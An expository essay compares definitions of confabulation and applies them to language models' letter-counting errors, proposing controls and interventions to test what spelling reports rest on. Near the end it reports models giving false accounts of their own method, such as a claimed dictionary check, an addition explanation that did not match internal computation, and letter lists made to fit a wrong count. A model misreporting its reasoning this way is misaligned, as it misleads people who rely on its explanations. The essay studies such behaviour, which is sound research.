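Language models give wrong answers about letters and digits for several reasons, but people often use one word for all of them. Many say "hallucination", while others prefer "confabulation", the neurologists' term for false stories some patients tell about their own past. Researchers disagree about how to define confabulation, so a model that always says "strawberry" has two r's is confabulating by one recent definition but not by another.

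### Patients who fill gaps in memory

Hirstein (2009), in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a collection on confabulation, gives the example of a man who retired from office work 20 years ago. Asked what he did yesterday, he replies that he was at the office doing the year-end inventory. German neurologists began calling such answers confabulations in the early 1900s, when they saw them in patients with Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder that often results from alcohol abuse.

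Patients may also invent further details to defend a false answer. *Stranger than Fiction* describes Henry, who has memory problems after damage to the front of his brain. He correctly reports that he is married with four children, but he thinks he married four months ago, when he actually married 30 years ago. When someone asks how he can already have four children, he replies that they are adopted, which is false. Henry believes his answers, and they are plausible given the little he remembers.

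*A Causal Theory of Mnemonic Confabulation* (Bernecker, 2017) compares clinicians' definitions of confabulation. Most require that the account is false and that the patient does not intend to deceive. The American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual does not formally define the term, but it mentions imaginary events that fill gaps in memory. Together, these define clinical confabulation as a false account that fills a gap in memory, without intent to deceive.

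Hirstein objects to the requirement that a confabulation be false. A patient with Korsakoff's syndrome might give the wrong day of the week four times and then happen to answer "Tuesday" on a Tuesday. The same process probably produced all five answers, so it seems arbitrary to classify the last one differently just because it is true.

He also thinks confabulation is not limited to memory. In split-brain patients, surgeons have cut the connection between the two halves of the brain. If such a patient closes his eyes and holds a key in his left hand, only the right half of his brain can identify it, and that half cannot speak. When someone asks what he is holding, he confidently names something else, such as a pen or a lighter.

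In his book *Brain Fiction* (2005), Hirstein therefore proposed a definition based on a person's grounds for a claim. Someone confabulates that p if and only if:

1. She claims that p.
2. She believes that p.
3. Her thought that p is ill-grounded.
4. She does not know that it is ill-grounded.
5. She should know that it is ill-grounded.
6. She is confident that p.

On this account, confabulation requires two failures. A system that supplies memories or perceptions breaks down, and the brain's checking processes then fail to reject the result. When patients' memory fails but their checking processes still work, they freely admit that they cannot remember. Condition 5 means that a properly working brain would have stopped the claim.

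Bernecker considers that condition too strict. In one experiment, people chose the best of several identical pairs of tights. They picked the pair on the right and said they chose it for its knit or sheerness. They had no way to observe that its position had influenced them, so Bernecker argues that one cannot expect them to have known.

His own definition covers only memory and is based on what caused the report. A person would not have a genuine memory without an earlier experience or thought. A confabulated memory does not depend on the past in this way, even if it happens to be true.

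### Two opposite tests for language models

*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) defines confabulations as claims that are "both wrong and arbitrary". An arbitrary answer depends on irrelevant details such as the random seed, a number that determines which tokens the software picks. In the paper's example, a model repeatedly given the same prompt about what the cancer drug sotorasib targets sometimes named the right protein variant and sometimes a wrong one.

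To find such answers, they sample ten replies to a question and group the ones that mean the same, so that "3" and "three" count as one answer. If P(c) is the share of replies in group c, a simple version of their measure is

semantic entropy = −Σ P(c) log₂ P(c), summed over all groups c

If all ten replies about "strawberry" are "2", the entropy is 0. If five are "2", three are "3" and two are "4", the entropy is about 1.49 bits. Farquhar and colleagues tested the full measure on 30 combinations of models and tasks. On average, a randomly chosen wrong answer had higher entropy than a randomly chosen right one 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

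They exclude consistent errors, such as when a model repeats a misconception from its training text or makes the same reasoning mistake every time. They think these errors have different causes and need different solutions.

Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, use almost the opposite test. They take a question that a model has answered wrongly and ask it again in about ten equivalent ways. The question then gets one of three labels:

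- It is a *semantic illusion* if any reply is correct.
- It is an *expressed uncertainty* if no reply is correct but at least one admits doubt.
- It is a *confabulation* if every reply is wrong and none admits doubt.

The term "semantic illusion" comes from research on people. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many answer "two", although they know the ark was Noah's. Kim and colleagues think a model also has the relevant knowledge if it answers correctly when the question is reworded. They tested Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B on factual questions. With ten rewordings, they classed 62% of the wrongly answered questions as semantic illusions, 36% as confabulations and 2% as expressed uncertainty.

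The two definitions can agree or disagree in every possible way about the number of r's in "strawberry":

| The model's answers | Confabulation for Farquhar and colleagues? | Confabulation for Kim and colleagues? |
|---|---|---|
| "2" with every seed and every wording | No | Yes |
| Sometimes "2" and sometimes "3" with the same wording | Yes, when it answers "2" | No |
| Sometimes "2" and sometimes "4", but never "3" | Yes | Yes |
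| Always "2" with one wording and always "3" with another | No | No |

A model that gives "2" every time is therefore clearly confabulating by Kim and colleagues' definition but clearly not by Farquhar and colleagues', although Yarin Gal is an author of both papers.

Both papers connect confabulation with missing knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues expect a model that lacks the answer to vary its made-up answers, while Kim and colleagues expect it to stay wrong however the question is worded. Glitch tokens show that a missing spelling can produce either pattern. ChatGPT reliably repeated " SolidGoldMagikarp" as "distribute", while GPT-3 switched between two unrelated replies to " guiActiveUn". An answer's stability is therefore weak evidence of whether the model had learned the spelling.

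### Six spelling reports compared

The definitions also disagree about other spelling reports. The table sets aside for now whether a model can have beliefs or intentions.

| Report | Clinical | Hirstein | Farquhar and colleagues | Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It has no exponent", after the tokenizer has turned 2⁵ into 25 | No: not about a memory | Probably not: the model could not have known | Only if the answer varies | Yes, if no prompt changes the answer |
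| A wrong spelling of an under-trained token | Yes, by analogy | Yes | Only if the spelling varies | Yes, if no equivalent prompt corrects it |
| "1" for a letter that occurs twice, although a probe can decode the count | Possibly, as failed retrieval | Yes, if the answer is only a habit | No, if the model always answers "1" | Yes, if no equivalent prompt corrects it |
| "2" after writing "s t r a w b e r y" and counting the r's | No: the model counted what it wrote | No | Yes, if the slip is random | No, if another attempt gives "3" |
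| "Hello World" for an invisible message | No: not about a memory | Yes | Unknown | Unknown |
| A memorized "3" for "strawberry" | No: it is true | Depends on what the model claims | No: it is true | No: it is true |

The clinical answers follow the strict definition of confabulation, which covers only memory. Some neurologists also apply the term to claims about the present, as with the split-brain patient and the key. In that broader sense, the reports about the exponent and the invisible message are much closer to confabulation, because the model describes something in its input without having the information it needs to do so.

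The exponent is a difficult case for Hirstein's definition. Even a perfectly trained model could not detect it, so condition 5 seems to fail. However, developers could train a model to warn users that its tokenizer removes exponents. If a well-designed model would give that warning, one could argue that this model should have known its answer was ill-grounded.

"Hello World" fits condition 5 much better. Hellmeier allowed the answer "Unsure", and Claude Sonnet 4 gave it once, so the model did not have to invent a message. Neither of the newer definitions can be applied, because he ran each prompt only once. The seven "Hello" and "Hello World" replies each came from a different watermarking method, so they do not show how stable any single answer was.

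The slip in copying "strawberry" shows a weakness in the definition based on random seeds. The model leaves out an r when it writes the word, then counts the r's it has written. If it makes this slip only with some seeds, its answer is wrong and arbitrary, so it fits the definition of a confabulation even though it has a clear basis. Farquhar and colleagues exclude systematic failures of reasoning, but a slip that occurs only with some seeds is not systematic.

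If developers trained the model on the right answer and it memorized the "3", its claim that "strawberry" has three r's is about as well-grounded as a fact that a person has read in a book. But if the model adds that it went through the letters one by one, it is making a separate claim about how it reached the answer, and that claim can be a confabulation even if the number is right.

### Does "spell it first" count as the same question?

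Under Kim and colleagues' definition, whether an error is a confabulation depends on which prompts count as equivalent. They allow paraphrases, different instructions and different sampling settings, as long as these don't add a hint. "How often does r occur in strawberry?" clearly qualifies, but it is less clear whether "Spell the word first, then count the r's" does.

The general rule seems to allow this prompt, because it changes only the instruction and adds no letters or numbers to the original question. If the model then writes out the ten letters correctly, it must have learned them in training. In *LLM The Genius Paradox*, GPT-4o was right nearly 100% of the time when it reasoned step by step, so allowing this prompt would classify most of its miscounts as semantic illusions.

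The instructions that Kim and colleagues used suggest the opposite. In three of the four, they asked for only the answer, and in one of those three they explicitly ruled out explanations. In the fourth, they asked for the most likely answer, or "I don't know" if the model was uncertain. Asking for only the answer makes little difference for a trivia question, which a model can usually answer without intermediate steps, but it matters a great deal for counting letters, because a model that has written "s t r a w b e r r y" can count separate tokens in its own text.

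The clearest solution is to test models with both answer-only and spell-first prompts and report the results separately. If a model miscounts with every answer-only prompt but is right after spelling the word, it has evidently learned the letters but doesn't count them correctly when it has to answer at once. Neither "confabulation" nor "semantic illusion" describes that situation well.

Adding spaces between a word's letters in the question is different and should count as a hint. A reader sees the same word, but the user has given the model letters that it would otherwise have had to recall.

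Tang and colleagues' repairs of glitch tokens are harder to classify. The repairs changed only how the text was split into tokens, not its wording, so the repaired question is equivalent to the original by Kim and colleagues' definition. But the model answered it using what it had learned about other tokens, so its success does not show that it knew the spelling of the original token.

A paraphrase can accidentally change a word's tokens, for example by putting "strawberry" in brackets. This rarely matters for the factual questions that Kim and colleagues studied. In a spelling test, though, the word should have the same tokens in every version, because otherwise a change in the answer may come from the tokens rather than the wording.

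### How often a lucky guess changes the label

A single correct reply is enough to reclassify a confabulation as a semantic illusion. That makes sense when a question has thousands of possible answers, since a model is unlikely to guess the right one. But spelling questions often have only a few possible answers, so a model could reply correctly by guessing.

Suppose a model knows nothing about a word's letters and picks 1, 2 or 3 at random each time. The chance that a guess is wrong is 2/3, so the chance of at least one right answer in ten independent tries is

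1 − (2/3)¹⁰ ≈ 98%

In general, with k equally likely answers, it is 1 − (1 − 1/k)¹⁰:

| Question | Possible answers | Chance of at least one lucky answer in ten |
|---|---|---|
| Does the word begin with a capital? | 2 | 99.9% |
| Does the letter occur once, twice or three times? | 3 | 98.3% |
| What is the fifth digit? | 10 | 65.1% |
| What is the third letter? | 26 | 32.4% |
| Which of 1,000 people did it? | 1,000 | 1.0% |

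A model that guesses the number of r's from three possible answers has about a one in 190,000 chance of never being right in 30 guesses, so it would almost always get the label for accessible knowledge. More rewordings make the problem worse. Kim and colleagues point out that additional prompts can turn confabulations into semantic illusions but not the reverse, so they treat the number of confabulations as an upper limit on missing knowledge.

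The calculation assumes that the guesses are independent. In Datta and colleagues' experiments, the Qwen and Gemma models answered "1" almost every time. If a letter occurs twice, a model that always answers "1" will be wrong in all ten tries, and the question will count as a confabulation. Two models that have equally little information about a word can therefore get different labels just because only one varies its guesses.

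A stricter rule could require more right answers than guessing would produce. If a model guesses among three counts, the chance of seven or more right answers in ten is about 2%. But a threshold of seven in ten would not suit the original factual questions. For a typical semantic illusion, only 13% to 17% of the 30 rewordings gave a right answer, depending on the model, so this threshold would reclassify nearly all semantic illusions as confabulations. A suitable threshold depends on how many answers are possible, and Kim and colleagues did not test questions about spelling.

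### Is every spelling report a confabulation?

Someone could accept all these distinctions and still argue that models confabulate whenever they report letters:

1. A model cannot see the letters in its input.
2. A report about something the model cannot see is not based on it.
3. A confident report that is not based on what it describes is a confabulation.
4. Therefore, every confident spelling report is a confabulation.

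The first two premises repeat the "tokens, not letters" argument, and the same replies apply. Premise 1 is false when each character has its own token, either because the tokenizer split the text that way or because the model wrote out the letters.

Premise 2 is true of discarded characters but false when the model has learned a token's spelling and uses it. The model then recalls the spelling without seeing the letters, as people do when they spell a word with their eyes closed, which we don't call confabulation.

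Bernecker's account of memory explains why. A person's answer depends on how she learned to spell the word, and a model's answer can likewise depend on its training text. If the word had been spelled differently in that text, the model would probably spell it differently too.

Premise 3 is close to Hirstein's view, since it does not require the report to be false. Farquhar et al. and Kim et al. would reject it because their definitions never count a correct answer as a confabulation. The argument therefore fails on their definitions, even if the other premises are true.

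A model's report about characters has no basis in those characters if they were discarded, if the model never learned the spelling, or if it encoded the letters but answers from habit. Such reports can be confabulations on Hirstein's approach even when they are correct by luck.

### Does the term import human psychology?

Some researchers object to using a psychiatric term for software. Hirstein's definition requires belief, confidence and a failure to know something one should know. The clinical definition excludes intentional deception, an exclusion that makes sense only for someone who could intend to deceive. If language models have no beliefs or intentions, "confabulation" may suggest a false explanation.

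The history of the term supports this concern. *Substance abuse and susceptibility to false memory formation* recounts that the neurologist Karl Bonhoeffer called one type "confabulation of embarrassment" in 1901. The name suggests someone covering up a memory gap to avoid awkwardness. No experiment on letter counting has found anything similar in a model. Language models also have no damaged checking system in Hirstein's sense, since developers may never have trained them to check their answers.

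Sui, Duede and colleagues (2024), in *Confabulation*, agree that using the term "confabulation" compares models to people, but note that using "hallucination" does too. They report that others prefer "confabulation" because it does not suggest that a model has sensory experiences, carries less stigma for people with mental illness, and also applies to healthy people, who often fill in details of a story without meaning to deceive.

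They describe confabulation as a tendency to create coherent stories, and they found that false chatbot replies were on average more story-like than true ones. Their own definition is less useful for spelling, because a wrong letter count such as "2" contains no story, even if the text around it is coherent.

A better reply to the objection is that confabulation can be defined without referring to psychology. Farquhar and colleagues need only a set of answers and a way to tell which are wrong. Kim and colleagues call a reply confident if it does not openly express doubt, whatever the model's internal state. We can similarly adapt Hirstein's idea of an ill-grounded claim by defining a confabulation as a confident report that is not based on the information it is supposed to convey. This definition keeps his point that a true answer can be a confabulation, without requiring the model to believe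 anything.

The objection still matters because "the model confabulated" can sound like an explanation when it may only mean that the answer was wrong. "The model answered '2' in all ten samples" is longer but more informative, and readers do not have to guess which definition of "confabulated" the writer means.

### What each definition requires researchers to know

The definitions differ in how much one has to know about the cause of an answer:

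| Definition | What researchers have to establish |
|---|---|
| Clinical | The answer is false, the model lacks the spelling or cannot retrieve it, and it does not intend to deceive |
| Hirstein | What the answer is based on, and whether the model should have detected the problem |
| Farquhar and colleagues | The answer is wrong and changes with the seed |
| Kim and colleagues | The answer is wrong and stays wrong, without any expression of doubt, in all equivalent prompts |
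| Hirstein without the psychology | What the answer is based on |

Outsiders can apply the definitions from Farquhar et al. and Kim et al. to a commercial chatbot without access to its internal vectors, but neither definition identifies a cause by itself. If a model always answers "2", it may have memorized a wrong answer, failed to learn the letters, or encoded the right count without using it. Varying answers do not establish that the model lacks the knowledge either, because it can make random slips in a procedure it knows well.

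A probe does not establish whether a false report is a confabulation either. Datta and colleagues decoded the right count from a model that gave the wrong one. The model may have answered "1" out of habit, which would make the answer ill-grounded, or it may have added up the letters incorrectly, in which case the answer would still have a basis.

### Where "I cannot tell" belongs

A model that answers "I cannot tell" makes no claim about the letters, so it does not confabulate about them on any of these definitions. It resembles the memory patients who admit that they cannot remember. For a collision pair such as 2⁵ and 25, "I cannot tell" is also the only answer about the exponent that is right for both strings.

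Kim and colleagues give such answers their own category, but they label each question based on all the replies to it. If a model gives nine confident wrong counts and admits doubt once, the question counts as expressed uncertainty. If the model first answers "I don't know" and later gives the right number when the question is reworded, the question is labeled a semantic illusion, which they classify as a hallucination. Because only three counts are likely, a lucky guess after an honest "I don't know" could easily get the question labeled a hallucination.

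The instructions also affect how many errors count as confabulations. When Kim and colleagues added a prompt that told the model to admit uncertainty, the share of confabulations fell from 36% to 4%, and expressed uncertainty rose from 2% to 32%. An error stops counting as a confabulation if the model admits uncertainty on even one prompt, so the models may still have given confident wrong answers to the others. But the drop shows that a test that doesn't invite "I don't know" can greatly overstate how many errors a model will always present as fact.

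A model can also be wrong when it says "I cannot tell." Suppose a chatbot says it cannot count the r's in a word because it receives only tokens, but gives the right number for hundreds of words when the user insists. It has the ability it denied having, so the denial may be a confabulation about the model itself, though not about the letters.

A model should also distinguish "I cannot tell" from "There is none". In *Large Language Models are Null-Shot Learners*, Taveekitworachai, Abdullah and Thawonmas (2024) told models to use an "Examples" section that was not in the prompt. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini Pro sometimes pointed out that it was missing. They had good grounds for saying so, because they had received the whole prompt. A model whose tokenizer has turned 2⁵ into 25 has no such grounds for denying that the original text had an exponent.

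## Testing whether a spelling report rests on the input

The wording of a spelling report doesn't show what the report is based on, but researchers can find out by changing one thing and checking whether the answer changes with it:

| Test | What the researchers change | What to expect if the answer rests on the characters |
|---|---|---|
| Negative control | A character that the tokenizer removes | Nothing can change, so only "I cannot tell" is justified |
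| Positive control | A character that reaches the model | The answer changes with the character |
| Altered spelling | A letter in a famous word | The answer differs from the famous one |
| Intervention | The information about a letter inside the model | The answer follows the edit |
| Confidence | Whether the character reaches the model | Stated confidence drops when it doesn't |
| Account of method | A step the model claims to have taken | The answer changes with that step |

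### A question the model cannot answer

A negative control is a question about something that cannot have reached the model. With a tokenizer that applies NFKC, researchers can use 2⁵ and 25, since both become 25. They put each string into the same prompt, encode the two complete prompts and confirm that all the token IDs match. The question is whether the original text contained a superscript digit, and the allowed answers are "yes", "no" and "I cannot tell".

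Suppose they test 100 such pairs, and the software always picks the most likely next token. The model then has to give the same answer to both members of a pair. The results might look like this:

| Answer | 100 texts with a superscript | 100 texts without one |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 10 | 10 |
| "No" | 80 | 80 |
| "I cannot tell" | 10 | 10 |

Of the model's 180 confident answers, 90 are right (10 "yes" answers about superscripts and 80 "no" answers about plain numbers). But in each case it gave the same answer about the other string in the pair, so all 180 are ungrounded, including the 90 that are right. If the researchers had tested only plain numbers, the model would have been right 80% of the time, and they might have concluded that it could detect superscripts.

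If the software picks tokens at random, the two columns will differ slightly. For a single pair with 100 runs per string and a true "no" rate of 80%, chance usually keeps the difference below

2 × √(2 × 0.8 × 0.2 / 100) ≈ 11 percentage points

A larger difference that persists in new runs means the control has failed, perhaps because the chat service passed the original text to the model by another route.

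Many spelling tests leave no room for "I cannot tell". In CharBench, for example, Uzan and Pinter asked for only a number. Researchers who allow "I cannot tell" as an answer need a rule for recognizing it. *AbstentionBench* (2025), which tests whether models decline unanswerable questions, has one in its grading instructions. They count "I don't know", other expressions of high uncertainty, and replies that point out a problem with the question, but not a direct answer without enough caveats.

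Tokenizers like GPT-4o's, which keep every character, have no collision pairs. Researchers can still create a negative control by converting the text themselves before they send it and then asking about the original. They have to tell the model that software may have changed the text, because otherwise "no" would be a reasonable answer about the text it received.

### A matched question it can answer

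A model that always outputs "I cannot tell" would score perfectly on the negative control. A positive control tests whether the model can answer when the information does reach it. NFKC leaves the caret in "2^5" unchanged, so researchers can ask the same model whether "2^5" and "25" contain a caret, allowing the same three answers. This time they confirm that the token IDs differ.

The two controls need different questions. If the model were asked in both whether the text contained an exponent, the prompt with a plain 25 would be identical in both, but "no" would be justified in one and unjustified in the other. Asking whether the text has a caret in one control, and whether the original text had a superscript in the other, avoids this conflict.

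The two results are most useful together:

| Caret | Superscript | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right for both strings | "I cannot tell" | The model uses the caret and recognizes that the superscript may be missing |
| Right for both strings | "Yes" or "no" | The model uses the caret but also makes claims about a character it did not receive |
| "I cannot tell" | "I cannot tell" | The model declines such questions in general |
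| The same "yes" or "no" for both strings | "Yes" or "no" | The model may be answering from habit in both cases |

In an unbalanced test, it is easy to miss a model's habit of giving the same answer regardless of the input. In *Linear Encoding of Character Level Information in GPT-J*, Watkins and Bloom (2023) asked GPT-J whether tokens contained particular letters. It tended to answer "Y" to everything, although it could often spell the same tokens. If every token in a test contained the letter, a model that always answered "Y" would get a perfect score.

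Questions about letter counts need more careful matching, because a word's general properties can reveal the answer. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which the right count is 1, 2 or 3. An earlier version of the test balanced only word length. A simple predictor given the number of repeated letters in a word, but not which letters they were, could still give the right count 59.4% of the time.

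The final version uses only words with exactly two repeated letters, meaning that the length minus the number of distinct letters is two. It has 66 examples for each combination of count and length, with lengths from six to nine letters. These are the scores of predictors that each know only one thing:

| What the predictor knows | Only length balanced | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Word length | 27.3% | 25.1% |
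| Number of repeated letters | 59.4% | 27.1% |
| Which letter the question is about | 46.0% | 22.2% |

Always giving the most common answer scores 27.1% in the final version, so these shortcuts no longer help. A predictor given the set of letters in the word still reaches 40.4%. A model must score clearly above 40.4% before its score is good evidence that it uses the number of times the letter occurs.

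Researchers can also change the tokens while keeping the letters the same, as Tang and colleagues did with glitch tokens. For example, a researcher can supply "unbelievable" as one token or as "un", "bel" and "ievable", a split that Ayoobi and colleagues found in a model's output. If the model's answer changes, it depends on the tokens and not just on the letters.

A wrong answer can be based on the wrong text. In Language Log's *Grok (mis-)counting letters again* (2024), the chatbot Grok counted four h's in a long sentence from the Declaration of Independence that contains 27. A reader noticed that the question itself had four lower-case h's. When the blogger asked again more explicitly, Grok gave 17. This is only an anecdote, but a positive control could have tested whether Grok was counting the h's in the question. If it was, its answer should have stayed at four if the blogger had changed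 the quoted sentence.

### Altered spellings

Even a well-matched control can't show that an answer about a famous word comes from its letters. If developers trained a model to say that "strawberry" has three r's, it will be right however little it knows about spelling. Adding or removing an r separates the two explanations:

| String | Number of r's | Answer from memory |
|---|---|---|
| strawberry | 3 | 3 |
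| strawbery | 2 | 3 |
| strawberrry | 4 | 3 |

In August 2025, a programmer ran an informal test that changed the word rather than its spelling. He asked ten models 100 times each how many r's are in "strawberry". Nine were right every time, but Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes answered two or four. He then asked, in 274 runs, how many b's are in "blueberry". Most models were again right every time, but GPT-5 Chat often answered three instead of two.

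GPT-5 Chat's results are what one would expect if it had memorized the answer for "strawberry". Its wrong answer for "blueberry" was also three, so it may have carried the number over from the famous "strawberry" question. But the test covered only two words, and other differences between them could explain the result. The test also gives little evidence about whether the models that got both words right counted the letters or memorized both answers.

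Rabe and colleagues published screenshots from November 2025 in which ChatGPT 5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini fail on variants of the question. Gemini, for example, gave a wrong answer when the prompt added an r to "strawberry" and included a confusing parenthesis. Other examples use misspelled and made-up words. These examples are also anecdotal, because Rabe and colleagues selected them from a few attempts to make the models fail. The screenshots show that such errors occur but not how often.

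The memorized spelling can interfere even when a model writes out its reasoning. *Decoder-Hybrid-Decoder Architecture for Efficient Reasoning with Long Generation* (2025) includes a model's reasoning about the r's in "strawberrry". The model first spells the word with three r's, as if it were "strawberry". It then lists the letters again and correctly places r's at positions 3, 8, 9 and 10. Next, it raises the possibility of a typo and incorrectly gives "strawberries" two r's. A wrong answer of "three" may therefore mean that the model corrected the spelling before counting. Asking about the word "exactly as typed" makes that less likely.

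Putting spaces between the letters doesn't rule out memorization either. Yang and colleagues found that models can rebuild whole words from separate characters, so a model could recognize "s t r a w b e r r y" and give the memorized number.

#### Invented words have different tokens

Testing with invented words prevents a model from relying on a memorized spelling of the whole word. But the tokenizer usually splits these words into short, familiar pieces, whose letters the model may have learned better than those of a long token. An invented word can therefore be easier to spell than a real one, which makes it hard to tell how much memorization contributed.

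*SyntaxBench* (2026) compared English words with random strings of the same lengths. Of 197 comparisons, each for a particular model, task and type of prompt, 25 showed a significant difference after correction for multiple comparisons. Random strings were easier in 23 of those. The shorter tokens in random strings could explain this, but so could the choice of letters. The random strings use all 26 letters equally, so they tend to have fewer repeated letters than English words.

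To separate the effects of memory and tokenization, researchers can test a real word in its usual tokens, the same word in shorter tokens, and an invented word with equally short tokens and the same letter count. If shorter tokens help, the model should do better on the real word when it is split into them. If the model does well on the real word in both forms but poorly on the invented one, it is more likely to have memorized the real word's spelling. New altered spellings are also better tests than well-known ones such as "strawberrry", which developers may by now have trained their models on.

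### Changing the letter information inside the model

Researchers with access to a model's internal vectors can change the information about a letter without changing the prompt. Watkins and Bloom tried this on GPT-J's embeddings. They trained one linear probe for each possible first letter. Each probe is mainly a direction w in embedding space, and the more closely a token's embedding e points in that direction, the more likely the token is to start with that letter.

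They split the embedding of " peace", for example, into the part that lies along the direction for P and the rest, and then subtracted k times the first part:

e′ = e − k · (e · w / ‖w‖²) w

Setting k = 1 removes the embedding's component along w, and setting k = 2 reverses it. The researchers put the new embedding into a prompt that asked for the token's first letter. With the original embeddings, GPT-J answered correctly for about 96.7% of tokens.

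In other tests, they added the direction for a random wrong letter and checked whether GPT-J now gave that letter. They also asked it to define the word, to see whether the change had damaged the meaning. Watkins and Bloom report these effects:

| Change to the embedding | Effect on the first letter | Effect on the definition |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the right letter's direction (k = 1) | Still right for about 94.5% | Usually little or none |
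| Reverse it (k = 2) | Still right for about 75% | Usually little or none |
| Add a wrong letter's direction, length 0.30 | Almost never gives the new letter | Little or none |
| Add it, length 0.61 | Gives the new letter about 98% of the time | Some definitions change |
| Add it, length 1.21 | Gives the new letter almost every time | Most definitions become wrong |

The additions are the strongest evidence that GPT-J uses this information. The model almost always gave the letter Watkins and Bloom chose, whereas it would have given many different letters if the changes had only disrupted it. With " body", for example, adding the direction for M changed the reported first letter to M, while GPT-J still defined the word as the physical structure of a living organism.

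The much smaller effect of removing a direction is consistent with this. Most embeddings point slightly away from the directions of all the wrong letters, so their values for those letters are slightly negative. Setting the right letter's value to zero therefore often leaves it the highest of the 26. Choosing the letter with the highest value still gives the right answer for 74.4% of tokens.

Larger values of k had more effect. GPT-J's first wrong answer was the token's second letter in 41.7% of the cases tested and its third letter in 24.3%. Only 13.7% of these answers were letters not in the token. The edit therefore seems to have removed information about the first letter while leaving much of the information about the others.

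But some of the information GPT-J uses must lie elsewhere. On average, k had to be about four times as large to produce a wrong answer from GPT-J as from the method that chooses the highest value. For " contact", GPT-J still answered C at k = 29, the largest value tested.

#### How large a change is acceptable?

A typical token embedding in GPT-J is about 1.0 away from the average embedding, and none is more than 1.31 away. Adding a vector of length 0.61 is therefore a large change, and adding one of length 1.21 pushes the embedding well outside the range of real tokens. Watkins and Bloom found that moving far enough in any random direction produces the same vague definitions, such as "a small round object".

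*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) measures how much the model's hidden state changes naturally between two matched prompts, then rescales the added vector to that size. Researchers could apply the same control to first letters by measuring the difference between the embeddings of two similar words with different initials. If adding a vector of that size also changed the answer, the result would be better evidence of how the model normally works.

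Editing an embedding also mainly tests the first letter. Hiraoka and Inui found that models supply later letters mostly in the layers above the embedding, so the edit may have little effect on those letters even when the model uses them.

#### Letter features in Gemma 2

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied first letters in the hidden states of Gemma 2 2B. They used sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to rewrite a hidden state as a sum of a few components called latents. Ideally, each latent has one meaning that people can recognize. One latent in layer 3 seemed to mean "starts with S" and detected such tokens with an F1 score of 0.81.

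But this latent stayed inactive on the token " short", although the model could spell it. A different latent, which responds to forms of the word "short", was active instead. Chanin and colleagues switched that latent off and measured

m = (score for the right letter) − (average score for the 25 wrong letters)

The score is the number the model assigns to a possible next token before it calculates probabilities. Switching off the "short" latent lowered m far more than switching off any other latent. The researchers then removed only the part of the "short" latent that pointed in the direction of a probe for S, and switching the latent off no longer had a significant effect. The model had used the information about S inside this latent to name the first letter.

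An intervention that has no effect can be misleading. If researchers had switched off only the "starts with S" latent, the answer for " short" would not have changed, and they might have wrongly concluded that the model did not use the letter. Chanin and colleagues found the same problem in every sparse autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of publicly available ones.

#### Adding letter information during training

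Rabe and colleagues' spelling-aware embeddings are also a kind of intervention, although they affect all of training. In tests with three solved examples in the prompt, the embeddings raised their largest model's accuracy from 12.6% to 27.4% at counting letters and from 10.3% to 16.2% at naming the letter at a given position, but the model never spelled a word backwards correctly with or without them.

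These gains suggest that missing letter information had limited the ordinary model, but part of the benefit may have another cause. When Rabe and colleagues gave each token the spelling of a random other token, the model still got almost three quarters of the improvement in predicting ordinary text. Testing a model with these shuffled spellings on counting would show how much of the counting gain comes from the right letters.

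### Does stated confidence reflect what the model received?

A model's high stated confidence doesn't show that it checked the letters. Researchers can test whether that confidence depends on the input the model received by asking for a confidence figure in both controls. It does if the model gives, for example, 95% for the caret and 50% for the superscript, but not if it gives 95% for both.

They can grade the figures with the Brier score,

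(p − y)²

where p is the stated probability that the answer is right, and y is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better. In a collision pair with equally common strings, a "yes" or "no" is right for one string and wrong for the other, so the average score is

((p − 1)² + p²) / 2

This is lowest at p = 0.5, where it is 0.25, and rises to about 0.45 at p = 0.95. A model that has to guess therefore scores best if it reports an even chance of being right.

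This test, too, has to include equal numbers of texts with and without a superscript. If 95% of the texts had none, a model that always answered "no" with 95% confidence would be perfectly calibrated, because its confidence would match how often it was right. Yet its answers would not depend on the text it was given.

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have measured stated confidence on questions about letters or digits. Hellmeier's watermark tests come closest, because they allowed "Unsure" as an answer. Models that had the watermark's code answered "Unsure" in 22 of 50 replies, but only nine of the other 28 replies contained the exact message.

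Studies of questions other than spelling give little reason to trust stated confidence. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 leading models using the Brier score. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and several reasonably accurate models scored worse than calibrated random guessing. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), average stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above accuracy and 25 to 60 points above the confidence implied by the probabilities of the models' output tokens.

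*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests a reason. A linear direction in the models' hidden states predicted well whether an answer was right, but stated confidence depended on a different, almost unrelated direction. If this is also true of spelling, a model could contain a signal that its spelling of a token is probably wrong and still state high confidence. But confidence may work differently when a model has to recall letters.

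### A model's account of how it counted

A model's claim that it went through a word letter by letter needs a separate test, because the claim can be false even when the letter count is right.

Anthropic described an example from arithmetic in March 2025. Claude 3.5 Haiku could add two-digit numbers correctly, and when asked how, it described the schoolbook method of adding the ones and carrying. Inside the model, however, one pathway estimated the sum while another computed its last digit. The model had probably learned its explanation from texts in which people describe how they add. The example shows that a correct answer is no evidence for the account that comes with it, though it doesn't prove that models' accounts of counting letters are also false.

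Some accounts describe steps that the model could not have taken. *The First Impression Problem* (2025) reproduces the written reasoning of a model that finds r's at positions 3, 8 and 9 of "strawberry". The model then writes that it must be wrong because it remembers the word having two r's. Later, it notes in brackets that it "pretends to check a dictionary" and reports what the dictionary says. The dictionary did not affect the result, though the listed letters may have. In the August 2025 test of "blueberry", GPT-5 Chat sometimes listed three b's to support its wrong count, and one list included the non-word "blueberrby". The model had already stated the number, so it may have made the list fit.

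If a model gives only a number and then claims to have counted letter by letter, researchers would have to look inside the model to check, as Anthropic did. If the model writes out the letters before it answers, they can test the claim by changing "s t r a w b e r r y" to "s t r a w b e r r r y", letting the model continue and seeing how many r's it reports. An answer of four would show that the count depends on the written letters. An answer of three could come from memory, but the model might also have noticed the extra r and corrected it, so researchers should repeat the test with words that have no famous answer.
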